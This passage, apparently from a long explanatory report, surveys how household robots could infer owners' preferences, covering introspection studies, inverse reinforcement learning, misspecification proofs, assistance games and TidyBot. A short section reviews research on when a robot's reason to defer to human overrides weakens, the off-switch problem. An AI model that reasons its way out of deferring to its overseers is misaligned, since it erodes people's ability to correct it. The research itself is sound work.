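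There are other reasons to expect less insight from an owner than from the study's participants. The participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, which few people do while tidying. They also saw every feature laid out in a table. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* acknowledges that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has spelled out for them, and that they may weigh features differently when choosing between real homes than between imaginary ones.

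People's accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the measured traits predicted it, including reasoning ability, experience with the kind of choice and how insightful people thought they were. A robot therefore couldn't decide how far to trust its owner's stated weights by asking whether the owner felt sure of them.

### How the question changes the answer

Even someone with good self-knowledge can give the wrong number if the question is vague. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, compared five schools of decision research and found that they agreed on the dictionary meaning of "weight" but defined and measured it differently in their work. One school asks people how important each consideration is, and generally doesn't test whether the resulting formula predicts their choices. Another warns that the numbers in its formula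 do not indicate importance.

The weight an attribute should get depends on how much the options differ on it. Take the vacuum cleaner and the hand brush from the living-room example, and suppose the owner would give up 0.7 units of cleaning to avoid one unit of noise. The brush makes 5 fewer units of noise, which is worth 3.5 units of cleaning to the owner, but it leaves 3 more units of dirt. The difference in noise should therefore get 54 per cent of the weight and the difference in dirt 46 per cent, which makes the brush the slightly better choice.

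Now the owner buys a quieter vacuum cleaner that makes 2 units of noise instead of 6. The brush is now only 1 unit quieter, which is worth 0.7 points, so noise should get only 19 per cent of the weight. But if the robot's app asks how important quiet is, the owner will probably think of the baby and give the same answer as before. The robot will then keep using the brush, although the owner would now much prefer the vacuum cleaner (by 8.6 points to 6.3). In experiments, people adjust their ratings when the range of outcomes changes, but usually not enough. A better question would mention the range, for example asking how much dirt the owner would accept to reduce the noise from 2 units to 1.

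When a questionnaire splits one consideration into several, people tend to give the parts more weight in total than they gave the whole. In the extreme case, an owner divides 100 points equally among whatever items are listed. If the items are dirt, noise, breakage and lost papers, noise gets 25 points. If the app replaces "noise" with "waking the baby", "annoying the neighbours" and "drowning out conversation", those three items get 50 points in total. The person who designs the questionnaire can therefore change the robot's priorities without meaning to.

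A third effect is harder to blame on careless wording, because both questions are perfectly clear. It is called preference reversal, and the classic examples use bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people who choose the safe bet over the long shot still put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose one of them is willing to buy or sell the safe bet for $3.50 and the long shot for $5. If they own the long shot, they will swap it for the safe bet, sell that for $3.50, and buy the long shot back for $5. They then own the long shot again but have lost $1.50.

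The usual explanation is that people give extra weight to information that resembles the answer they have to give. A price is an amount of money, so the $16 prize stands out when people price the bets, while the near-certainty of winning stands out when they choose between them. An owner asked how many minutes of robot time a vase is worth may think more about minutes than an owner choosing between a fast plan and a careful one. One answer could put the vase's value above the 300-minute threshold calculated earlier and the other below it.

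### Preferences made up on the spot

The psychologist Amos Tversky considered this dependence on the question perhaps the main reason to think that people construct their preferences. On this view, which Slovic set out at length in 1995, people often have no ranking in their heads and put together an answer when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. The traditional view is that they already have a ranking, which a good question reveals. If people do construct their preferences, a robot that asks about the vase is partly creating the preference it is trying to measure.

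One reply is that people construct preferences mainly when a choice is new to them. Few people have priced a bet with an 11 in 36 chance of winning, though nearly everyone has chosen a mug. The economist Charles Plott argued that people discover what they want through practice, so their choices become more consistent as they repeat a decision and live with the results.

Morris and colleagues provide some support for this reply. Their calculations assumed that each person kept the same weights for all 100 choices, and checks found no strong sign that people hadn't. But all the choices took place in one session, with the features presented the same way each time, so the results are little evidence of whether someone would use the same weights a month later or if the question took another form.

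At home, the most settled preferences are probably about things people do every day and notice when they go wrong. Somebody who has woken a baby by vacuuming knows roughly how much noise is too much. People also know which cup they reach for, whether they mind crumbs, and where they look for their keys. Their answers to questions about these things should be fairly steady and should match their behaviour.

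Hardly anyone has had enough practice with small risks to say whether a 2 per cent chance of breaking a vase is worth taking to save six minutes, because a person who takes that risk usually breaks nothing and learns nothing. New owners also have no experience of choices that arise only with a robot, such as whether a machine with a camera may read an envelope to find out where it belongs. Preferences stated during set-up deserve least trust in these cases, and there is also little past behaviour to learn from.

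### Knowing how without knowing the rule

People may have a stable standard and still be unable to state it. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions by following written rules. Interviewing specialists to get the rules became one of the slowest parts of the work. Specialists could decide cases quickly but struggled to explain how, and the rules they offered often failed on the next case. Philosophers and psychologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but struggle to put into words.

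Pressing people to explain does not always help. Hixon and Swann (1993) describe experiments in which people learned less well after researchers encouraged them to reflect on strategies they normally used without thinking. They quote the psychologist Arthur Reber's explanation that "Looking for rules will not work if you cannot find them".

A person can fold a fitted sheet, wring a cloth until it is damp enough for a wooden floor, or stack a dishwasher so that everything gets clean, and still have trouble explaining how. But much of this knowledge is about how to do the job, which the robot's manufacturer can supply. The objective is about what counts as a good result, and someone who can't explain how to fold the sheet may find it easy to say that it should fit on the shelf without creases.

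Tacit knowledge makes the objective itself hard to specify when people can recognise a standard but cannot define it, such as whether a room looks tidy. An owner may see at a glance that the cushions are wrong but be unable to say what would make them right. The robot would probably learn more from photographs of the room when the owner is happy with it than from an interview, and photographs are quicker to provide than weeks of observation.

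### What people want robots to do, and how much they differ

Surveys can show which jobs people want to hand over to a robot. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, asked 1,461 people in the United States to rate how much they wanted a robot to do everyday activities, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each person saw batches of 50 activities from a list of 2,090, and each activity received 50 ratings. Activities' average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, and the overall mean was 5.16. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and games scored near the bottom.

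In a pilot, the researchers asked about a "robot", an "assistant" or "automation", and found no significant difference between the three wordings. Asking people to pick the best and worst of several activities produced a ranking close to the one from the 10-point scale. The method of asking therefore mattered little, at least for this simple question. That fits the view that preferences about familiar things are steadier, though two rankings of a whole group can agree even when individuals' own answers are quite inconsistent.

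The main survey cannot be used to measure how much people wavered. Li and colleagues repeated four questions to each respondent to test attention, counted a difference of more than two points as a failure, and rejected anyone who failed twice. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it also removes careful people who hadn't made up their minds.

The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Under 6 per cent reported a disability, and Li and colleagues suggest separate surveys for disabled and elderly people, who may have most to gain from household robots. The researchers also left out activities that involve other people or live animals because their simulator couldn't handle them, so the survey misses much of what matters in the living room before a party.

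A rating of 10 for washing the floor doesn't show how the person wants it washed. Li and colleagues had laypeople write one definition for each of 1,000 activities, giving its starting and finished states. Experienced reviewers rated the definitions' reasonableness at an average of 4.98 out of 5. The score shows that people can recognise a sensible way to put things away, but not that they would choose it themselves. A reviewer who keeps cereal in a cupboard can still find it reasonable to keep it on a shelf.

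The Plymouth doctors show why scores like these shouldn't be taken as evidence that people agree. They saw identical patients, yet their ratings had an agreement of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1. Some of the disagreement was about values. Nineteen doctors said they would be less likely to prescribe to a smoker and 11 said more likely, and several of the first group asked why they should help someone who wouldn't help themselves. Where things belong at home is less serious, but people also have less reason to agree about it because there is no textbook to follow.

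Li and colleagues asked respondents how many people they lived with, but did not compare the answers of people in the same home. A robot has to deal with everyone in the home. Suppose one partner's weight on noise is 0.2 and the other's is 0.9. In the living-room example, the first wants the vacuum cleaner and the second wants the brush. The average weight, 0.55, selects the vacuum cleaner, so only the first partner gets what they want. With weights of 0.4 and 0.9, the average would be 0.65, which selects the brush, and only the second partner would get what they want. A couple might prefer to take turns, or to let whoever is looking after the baby decide, but no single weight on noise expresses either arrangement.

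Disagreement can also look like indecision. Suppose one partner moves the post to the desk every morning and the other moves it back to the kitchen every evening, each with a firm view of where it belongs. A robot that tracks only the post will infer that one person keeps changing their mind. It could detect the disagreement by recording who moved the post, or somebody could explain it in one sentence, but the couple would still have to agree on where the post should go.

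### Choices in which neither option is better

Sometimes a person with plenty of time and full information still can't rank two options. Wang (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, calls a choice hard when the person prefers neither option but isn't indifferent between them. For example, if water is coming through the ceiling and the robot has time to save either a box of a child's drawings or a grandmother's rug, a parent may be unable to say which to save.

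Philosophers have a test for whether the parent values the two equally. If so, any small bonus should settle the choice, so the parent should choose the rug once the robot can save a cushion with it. But most parents would find the choice just as hard as before. As with the drawing and the heirloom earlier, no single total can represent their preferences.

Wang argues that Pareto optimisation, the main alternative to a single total, also fails. It discards an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. It would keep both the drawings and the rug, but it would also keep both the vacuum cleaner and the brush, which most owners could choose between easily, so it doesn't identify the hard choices. Wang thinks a machine could learn to recognise hard choices by combining several models, but that no known technique would let it resolve them as people do, by deliberating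 and sometimes changing their aims.

Watching the parent would not remove the difficulty. In an emergency they have to grab something, and a robot that sees them take the rug may infer that rugs are worth more than drawings. If they take the drawings next time, the robot may infer that the two are worth about the same and that the parent's choice involves some random error. Adding a cushion to either option would then be enough to change which one the robot saves.

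Constructed preferences cause a similar problem. If an owner's priorities depend on how a choice is presented, a robot will learn different weights from watching them choose between products in a shop than from watching them tidy, and watching either for longer will only increase its confidence in the weights for that setting. Judgement analysis has a similar weakness, because it produces weights even for a person who has no policy. Someone would have to check whether those weights still predicted the owner's choices in another week or another room.

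## What can be inferred from behaviour in principle

Judgement analysis works from choices that a researcher has designed in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to ordinary behaviour, where nobody has arranged the options and each action affects what the person can do next. In one common version, the robot never settles on a single reward function. It keeps a probability for each candidate and updates them as it watches:

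1. It records a choice, together with the options the person turned down.
2. It takes a list of reward functions the person might have, each with a starting probability.
3. For each reward function, it calculates how likely somebody with those preferences would be to make that choice.
4. It multiplies each probability by the result, then rescales them all so that they add up to 1.
5. It repeats the last two steps for every new choice.

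The third step needs an assumption about how people turn preferences into actions. If the robot assumed that people always choose perfectly, it would have to rule out "values the vase" for ever after seeing the owner pile it on a tray once. Many researchers therefore use the noisy-rationality model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

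chance of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is about 2.718 raised to the power x. The number β (beta) measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If β is 0, the person is equally likely to choose any option. When β is large, the person almost always chooses the best one. An option's value includes what the person expects to gain later, as Skalse and Abate (2022) explain in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, putting on rubber gloves can have a high value because of the washing-up that follows.

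### Working out whether the owner values the vase

Suppose an owner clearing the table can carry the vase separately or pile it on the tray with the dishes. If they value the vase, carrying it separately is worth 1 unit more to them than carrying everything together. If they don't, it is worth 1 unit less, because it takes an extra trip.

With β at 1, an owner who values the vase carries it separately with a probability of 2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 1), or 73 per cent. An owner who doesn't value it does so 27 per cent of the time. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the owner carry the vase separately once, the probability that the owner values it rises to 73 per cent. Each sighting multiplies the odds by 2.718, so three sightings bring them to about 20 to 1.

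| Times the owner carried the vase separately | Probability that they value it, β = 1 | Probability that they value it, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 3 | 95% | 57% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Each choice reveals less about what the owner wants when the owner chooses less consistently. If β, which measures this consistency, is 0.1, the robot needs ten times as many observations to become equally sure.

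The robot's conclusion also depends on its starting probabilities. If the manufacturer knows that nine in ten people value a vase they keep on the table, the robot can start at 90 per cent. With β at 1, a single observation raises that to 96 per cent, so most of the robot's confidence comes from what the manufacturer knew about other people.

The formula depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value. An owner who cares a lot about the vase but often acts without thinking can therefore behave exactly like one who cares a little and always pays attention. Skalse and Abate proved that assuming the wrong β doesn't change how the learned reward function ranks different ways of behaving, if the rest of the model is right and the robot has unlimited observations. But after only three observations, a robot that assumes a β of 1 will be 95 per cent sure about the vase even if the true β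 is 0.1, which would justify only 57 per cent confidence.

### When a bad back looks like a precious vase

The owner might instead make two trips because they have a bad back, which makes the lighter load worth 1 more to them, and care nothing for the vase. The robot now has three possibilities to consider: the owner values the vase, has a bad back, or neither. If these start out equally likely and β is 1, then after three separate trips the vase and the bad back each have a probability of 49 per cent. Another hundred trips would bring both to almost exactly 50 per cent, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour.

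The owner can ignore this difference, but it affects what the robot should do. A robot can't hurt its back, so if the vase doesn't matter, it should carry everything at once.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that this kind of ambiguity is built into the problem, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour the best choice. Songhwai Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, outline the proof for rewards that depend only on the current situation. Behaviour is best if, in every situation, the chosen action leads to at least as much future reward on average as any other action. The reward for the current situation cancels out, since the person receives it whatever they do next, leaving a set of inequalities that compare possible futures. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because every future is then worth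 the same. If two reward functions satisfy them, so does their sum, so the owner's behaviour could also reflect both a slightly bad back and a slight fondness for the vase.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing among the candidate reward functions by favouring those that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but it can't distinguish a reward for protecting the vase from one for sparing the bad back, because both favour two trips by the same margin.

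Seeing the owner in a different situation can distinguish a bad back from a wish to protect the vase. Suppose the owner has a heavy stack of plastic plates to carry and no vase. Someone with a bad back will probably still make two trips, while someone who was protecting the vase will probably make one. If the robot has already seen three separate trips with the vase, seeing the owner carry the whole stack at once raises the probability that they value the vase from 49 to 71 per cent. After three such sightings it is 91 per cent. More general results also show that observing somebody in several environments reduces the ambiguity. Some of this variety occurs naturally in a home, as guests come and go and the baby sleeps or wakes, but an owner who never moves the vase will never provide the comparison the robot needs.

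Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a machine can perform nearly as well as the person it watches even if it never recovers that person's reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known considerations. If a robot removes as much dirt and makes as much noise as the owner does, then dirt removed minus *w* times noise is the same for both, whatever *w* is. They suggest the method for tasks such as driving.

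The guarantee depends on a complete list of considerations that somebody still has to supply. A robot that matches its owner also inherits the owner's limitations. If an owner with a bad back makes extra trips to avoid carrying heavy loads, the robot will keep making those trips even if it could carry everything at once.

### Wrong assumptions about the owner

In the last example, the robot had the bad back on its list of possible explanations. If the true explanation is missing from the list, the robot will attribute the owner's behaviour to some preference they don't have. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways this can happen.

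One mistake in inferring what people want from their behaviour is to assume that they know more than they do. When somebody walks to a café that has already closed, a machine that assumes they knew the opening hours may conclude that they wanted a walk. Similarly, if an owner looks for the car keys every morning, a robot that assumes the owner knows where they are may conclude that the owner enjoys looking for them.

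Procrastination is another source of error. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, because waiting gains nothing. After she had put it off for six days, a program that used the standard noisy model gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the paper. When she finally finished it, the program could fit her behaviour only by treating it as highly random, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second program allowed for the possibility that Alice gives extra weight to whatever is unpleasant right now, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. It never gave a high probability that she didn't care. The choice between these models could determine whether a tidying robot throws away a tax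 letter that has been on the sofa for a week.

Long-term plans are also easy to misread. Suppose somebody spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time, and could predict better than a model that has the right goal but gets a few details wrong. Steinhardt and Evans add that researchers usually have brief records of many people, which makes such plans hard to detect. A home robot is better placed because it can watch the same family for months, though it doesn't see what they do at work or school.

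A robot can also be wrong about which options the owner had. Suppose the cupboard where the vase would be safe is full, so the owner leaves the vase on the table and carries the dishes past it. If the robot assumes that the cupboard was available, it will conclude that protecting the vase wasn't worth a minute's effort to the owner. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated different errors of this type. Some did no harm on average, but others made the robot learn the opposite of the truth, because the best of the person's few real options could be the worst of the options the robot assumed they had.

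### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate worked out mathematically which errors inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate. Their results favour the noisy-rationality model over the assumption that people always choose perfectly, because that assumption tolerates no errors. With the noisy model, the robot will eventually learn a reward function that recommends the right behaviour as long as the owner chooses the best option more often than any other in each situation, even if their mistakes don't follow the model's formula. This covers an owner who is usually careful with the vase and occasionally careless, for whatever reason, but not one who is so tired every evening that they usually pile the vase on the tray and regret it.

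Two other errors are more dangerous. The first is assuming the wrong discount rate, which is how much less a reward counts if it comes later. Suppose a reward function gives 9 points for picking up a cup and takes away 10 for putting it down a moment later. For an owner who counts the next moment at 90 per cent of the present one, these cancel out (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). The owner behaves as if neither existed, so watching can't reveal whether they do. But somebody who counts the next moment at 80 per cent would gain 1 point (9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1), and would have a reason to keep picking cups up and putting them down. A robot that assumes the wrong discount rate is therefore not guaranteed to learn the right behaviour.

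The other dangerous error is misunderstanding how the world responds to actions. An owner might leave a shoe in the nursery doorway to stop the door from slamming in a draught and waking the baby. A robot that doesn't know about the draught could infer that the owner likes having a shoe there.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even very mild errors of this kind can make the inferred reward function very wrong. This is a worst-case result, so it rules out a general guarantee that small errors have small effects, but it does not show how often a robot in a real home would go wrong. Limiting the possible reward functions can remove the problem in special cases, such as when only one event earns any reward, but it usually changes little.

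Even if a robot has a perfect model of its owner, what it has learned may not apply after the world changes. A different starting point is harmless, so the robot should cope if the papers start on the floor instead of the sofa. A change in the effects of actions is riskier. If the family replaces a carpet with polished wood, a reward function that fitted everything they did on the carpet may recommend the wrong way to carry water across the new floor.

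Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models led to smaller ones. Designers can build known biases into the model, as Steinhardt and Evans did for procrastination, or let the machine learn them from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn a person's biases and reward function in separate steps. Skalse and Abate also doubt that anyone could ever build a model of human behaviour with no errors, "except possibly in very narrow domains".

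### Telling preferences from mistakes

It might seem that a robot could watch for long enough to learn both what its owner wants and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They divide every explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into actions, including all the person's biases. Here are four explanations for an owner who nearly always protects the vase:

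| Explanation | What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | An unbroken vase | Fairly well, with some slips |
| Perfect | To do exactly what they did, slips included | Perfectly |
| Opposite | A broken vase | Badly, in a way that reverses the sensible planner |
| Indifferent | Nothing | In the same way whatever they want |

All four predict the same actions in every situation, so no observation can tell them apart. This makes the problem worse than the bad-back example, which a test with plastic plates could settle. The proof already assumes that the machine knows what the person would do in any circumstances.

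The first part of the proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. This pair fits the behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half of the largest loss possible.

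Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. To test whether that would help here, Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program for the sensible explanation can also calculate what the owner does. Adding a few lines that award 1 point for whatever the owner does and 0 for anything else turns it into the perfect explanation. A few added lines can also turn it into the indifferent explanation. Both are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation there is. The opposite explanation only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, one for the reward function and one for the planner, which cancel out.

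They also argue, though they have no proof, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

An obvious objection is that nobody believes the owner wants a broken vase. When Armstrong published an informal version of the argument online, one commenter pointed out that a person who uses a knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, has given good evidence against the opposite explanation. Armstrong replied that any particular absurdity is easy to reject, but many others remain, and nobody had stated a sufficient set of assumptions in enough detail. He added that he wanted to make inverse reinforcement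 learning work, not abandon it.

The commenter's test also assumes that people generally don't want to be stabbed. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake. They often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

A tidying robot may need only a modest set of assumptions to infer what people want from their behaviour. The manufacturer could assume that people usually want their belongings intact and their babies asleep, and that a breakage followed by swearing was an accident. These assumptions are much easier to write than the right weight to give noise, and nearly every home can use the same ones. But they are still specifications, so a robot that learns by watching depends on someone having correctly specified part of what people want.

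General assumptions help least where families differ. An owner who leaves the dishes overnight may not mind them, or may mind very much but be too exhausted to wash them. Armstrong gives the example of a machine that presses one button until someone flips a switch, then presses another. The switch might override the machine's preference, free the machine from a constraint, or change its preference. Similarly, an owner who puts the cushions back on the sofa only when their partner comes home may be giving in to the partner, may finally have someone to hold the baby, or may care about cushions only in company. The owner could easily say which explanation is right.

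### Assistance games

So far the robot has watched an owner who acts as if it weren't there. An assistance game describes what happens when both take part. The original definition, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), has four main elements:

- A person and a robot act in the same environment and observe each other's actions.
- Both receive the same reward.
- Only the person knows the reward function.
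- Both know the starting probabilities of the possible reward functions.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a recent, very similar version in which the person and the robot take turns. Neither earns reward directly for teaching or learning, but the person has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn, because a robot that knows more about the reward function can earn more for both.

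The robot's uncertainty also determines when it should ask the owner. In the vase example, choosing the wrong way to carry the vase counts as a loss of 1. After one observation with β at 1, the robot's best guess has a 27 per cent chance of being wrong, so a reliable answer from the owner would reduce the expected loss by 0.27. After three observations, an answer would reduce it by only 0.05. If interrupting the owner counts as a loss of 0.1, the robot should ask after the first observation but not after the third.

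This calculation is reliable only if the robot's model of the owner is accurate. If the true β is 0.1, an answer is still worth 0.43 after three observations, and a robot that assumes a β of 1 will stop asking too soon. If the robot has considered the bad back, an answer remains worth about 0.5 no matter how many times it watches the owner move the vase.

A robot that is uncertain about what its owner wants has a reason to let the owner overrule it, because an owner who says "leave that" is giving it information about their preferences.

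### When the owner is trying to teach

People may behave differently if they know a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a person who can walk on grass or on a pavement. If the grass is allowed, someone who just wants to get across may use either. Someone who is teaching will choose the grass, to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects to be taught will therefore treat a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden, and will be wrong if the person just happened to go that way.

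They proved that it is safer to assume that people are not teaching. The four possible combinations always rank in this order, from best to worst, although neighbours may tie:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot doesn't expect it.
3. The person acts normally, and the robot doesn't expect teaching.
4. The person acts normally, and the robot expects teaching.

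Of the four pairings of person and robot, the best is a person who teaches with a robot that expects teaching, because that robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher. The second best is a person who teaches with a robot that takes actions at face value, because teaching by definition improves on normal behaviour with such a robot. The third is a person who acts normally with a robot that takes actions at face value. It beats the fourth, a person who acts normally with a robot that expects teaching, because a robot that takes actions at face value is the best partner for someone who acts normally.

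Milli and Dragan checked this against data from 60 people who had moved through small grids in which some tile colours could lose them points. Even for participants who knew that another person would learn from their route, software that assumed they were not teaching identified the safe colours at least as well as software that assumed they were, though the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that not everyone taught. The model of a teacher was the better description of only 70 per cent of those asked to teach.

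A model that predicts owners' behaviour more accurately won't necessarily be better for inferring what they value. In a household version of an example by Milli and Dragan, six of nine owners value their vases. Four of the six put the vase in a cupboard and two carry it separately. Of the three who don't care, two pile everything on a tray and one carries the vase separately. A model with exactly these proportions predicts behaviour best. But if the robot starts with even odds that an owner values the vase, then sees the owner carry it separately, this model leaves the probability at 50 per cent, because a third of each group does that. A less accurate model, in which four of the six owners who value their vases carry them separately and two use the cupboard, raises it to 67 per cent. That is closer to the truth, since two of the three owners who carried the vase separately did value it.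 The accurate model does worse only because the robot's starting odds are wrong. If the robot started with the true proportion, six in nine, the accurate model would also give 67 per cent.

Milli and Dragan warn that researchers who give up specifying objectives may only end up with the equally difficult task of specifying people.

Teaching can also become manipulation when a robot serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that learns from several people and tries to maximise their combined reward. In the earlier example, the couple's weights on noise, 0.2 and 0.9, averaged out in favour of the vacuum cleaner. If the second partner behaves as though their weight were 1.1, the average rises to 0.65 and the robot switches to the brush. To keep up the pretence, that partner has to accept more dirt than they would really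 choose, and the paper examines how far such sacrifices discourage people from misleading the robot.

### Recent criticism of assistance games

Assistance games have long been hard to solve except in very small examples. *AssistanceZero* (2025) partly overcomes this difficulty with a method that handles more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier work was limited to about ten. Other recent criticisms concern the assumptions behind assistance games, which faster computation doesn't change.

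*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) points out that in practice people and machines are unlikely to share knowledge of the starting probabilities. This matters for teaching because the owner has to know what the robot still needs to learn. An owner who assumes the robot knows about the baby won't think to show it how to be quiet.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the argument for deferring to people weakens if the robot is overconfident, if the person's decisions are too irrational to be informative, or if the robot can get the same information elsewhere. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a person making a hard choice will look irrational to the robot. The parent who saves the rug once and the drawings another time could therefore give the robot less reason to defer, even though most people would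 want to make that sort of decision themselves.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games treat facts about what people do as instructions for what a machine should do. If some values can't be measured against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the "true" utility function that the robot is trying to estimate doesn't exist. The paper still accepts that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches. Its objection is strongest for hard choices like the one between the rug and the drawings, but a tidying robot will seldom face such choices.

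Another of its criticisms, which applies to ordinary chores, is that a machine changes the environment it works in, so a reward function inferred from earlier behaviour may no longer apply. The 2016 definition doesn't allow for this because it treats the person's reward function as fixed. Even when someone's preferences stay the same, their behaviour can change once there is a robot in the house. For example, an owner may leave papers on the floor because the robot will pick them up, but still care about tidiness as much as before.

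## Experiments with machines that learn household preferences by watching

The state of a living room is evidence of what its owners want. If a vase has stood on the table for years and is still in one piece, the people who live there have probably been careful not to break it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that uses this kind of evidence. From a single observation of the room when the robot starts work, it infers what people must have wanted for the room to end up that way, without observing anyone's behaviour.

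### Learning from an unbroken vase

In the main example of *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase standing in the way. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) work out her preference by elimination. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it. If she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The remaining explanation is that she wants it intact.

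An intact vase is stronger evidence that its owner is careful when there have been more chances to break it. Suppose a careless owner has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it on any evening, and a careful owner has a 0.5 per cent chance. After one evening, an intact vase raises the probability that the owner is careful only from 50 to 51 per cent. After 60 evenings, the vase would have survived in 74 per cent of careful homes but only 5 per cent of careless ones, so the probability rises to 94 per cent.

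The program doesn't know what Alice did on those evenings, so it considers every possibility:

1. It guesses how much weight Alice gives to each item on a list of considerations, such as broken vases and standing on the carpet.
2. Using the noisy-rationality model, it calculates how likely somebody with those weights would be to take each possible series of actions.
3. It adds up the probabilities of every series that would leave the room as the robot found it.
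4. It adjusts the weights to increase that total, and repeats the process until it can't improve them.

Anything that would have happened regardless of Alice's wishes has little effect on the weights. A vase gathers dust whether or not she likes dust, so a dusty vase isn't evidence that she likes it.

The robot then adds the inferred weights to the objective it was given. Shah and colleagues tested this on small grids where the given objective left something out, and compared it with two of the general side-effect penalties described earlier, one for any change from the room's starting state and one for making situations unreachable.

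| Test | What the robot should do | Penalty for any change | Penalty for unreachable situations | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Go around it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train moving on a track | Avoid stepping on it | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple trees and a basket, with no instruction | Pick apples | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a new battery, which the instruction doesn't mention | Replace the battery | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
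| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Go around it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalised for any change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery test, one of two spare batteries was gone and the train was running. The program correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but it also inferred that she disliked batteries, since either would explain why one had been used up. This is the same ambiguity as with the bad back and the precious vase, though here it did no harm.

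The program failed the last test because Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so the program could infer nothing about her wishes from the vase being intact. It did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then also considered routes that passed the vase, and the robot went around the vase. In a real home, a fragile glass at the back of a cupboard might likewise survive for years only because nobody opens the door.

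The program also needs a rough idea of how long people have been acting in the room. It learns little if it assumes too short a time, and if it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid but can misjudge what people want done. For example, if it assumes that somebody picked only two apples in 100 steps, it may conclude that they don't want apples very much.

For a tidying robot, the most serious difficulty is that the room is a mess when the owner asks for help. The program treats the room as the result of what people want, so the inferred weights give the robot no reason to pick up the cushions and may penalize it for doing so. Shah and colleagues balanced the inferred and given objectives by tuning a single number. They suggest that a better program would separate the task Alice was doing from the things she wanted to leave unchanged, or would ask her when the two objectives conflict.

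Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. The program started with a full description of what every action would do. A person also had to think of adding "number of broken vases" to its list of considerations, but did not have to specify how much broken vases mattered.

### From a few examples to a rule

A tidying robot also needs to know where each object belongs, including objects it has never seen before. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to work this out from a few examples. A person might type that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while black and dark purple shirts go in the closet. The model summarises this as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and applies the rule to a beige shirt. The examples served the same purpose as demonstrations, although the robot didn't watch anyone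 put clothes away.

The researchers tested the method on 96 written scenarios with 672 new objects:

| What the language model had to go on | New objects it put in the right place |
|---|---|
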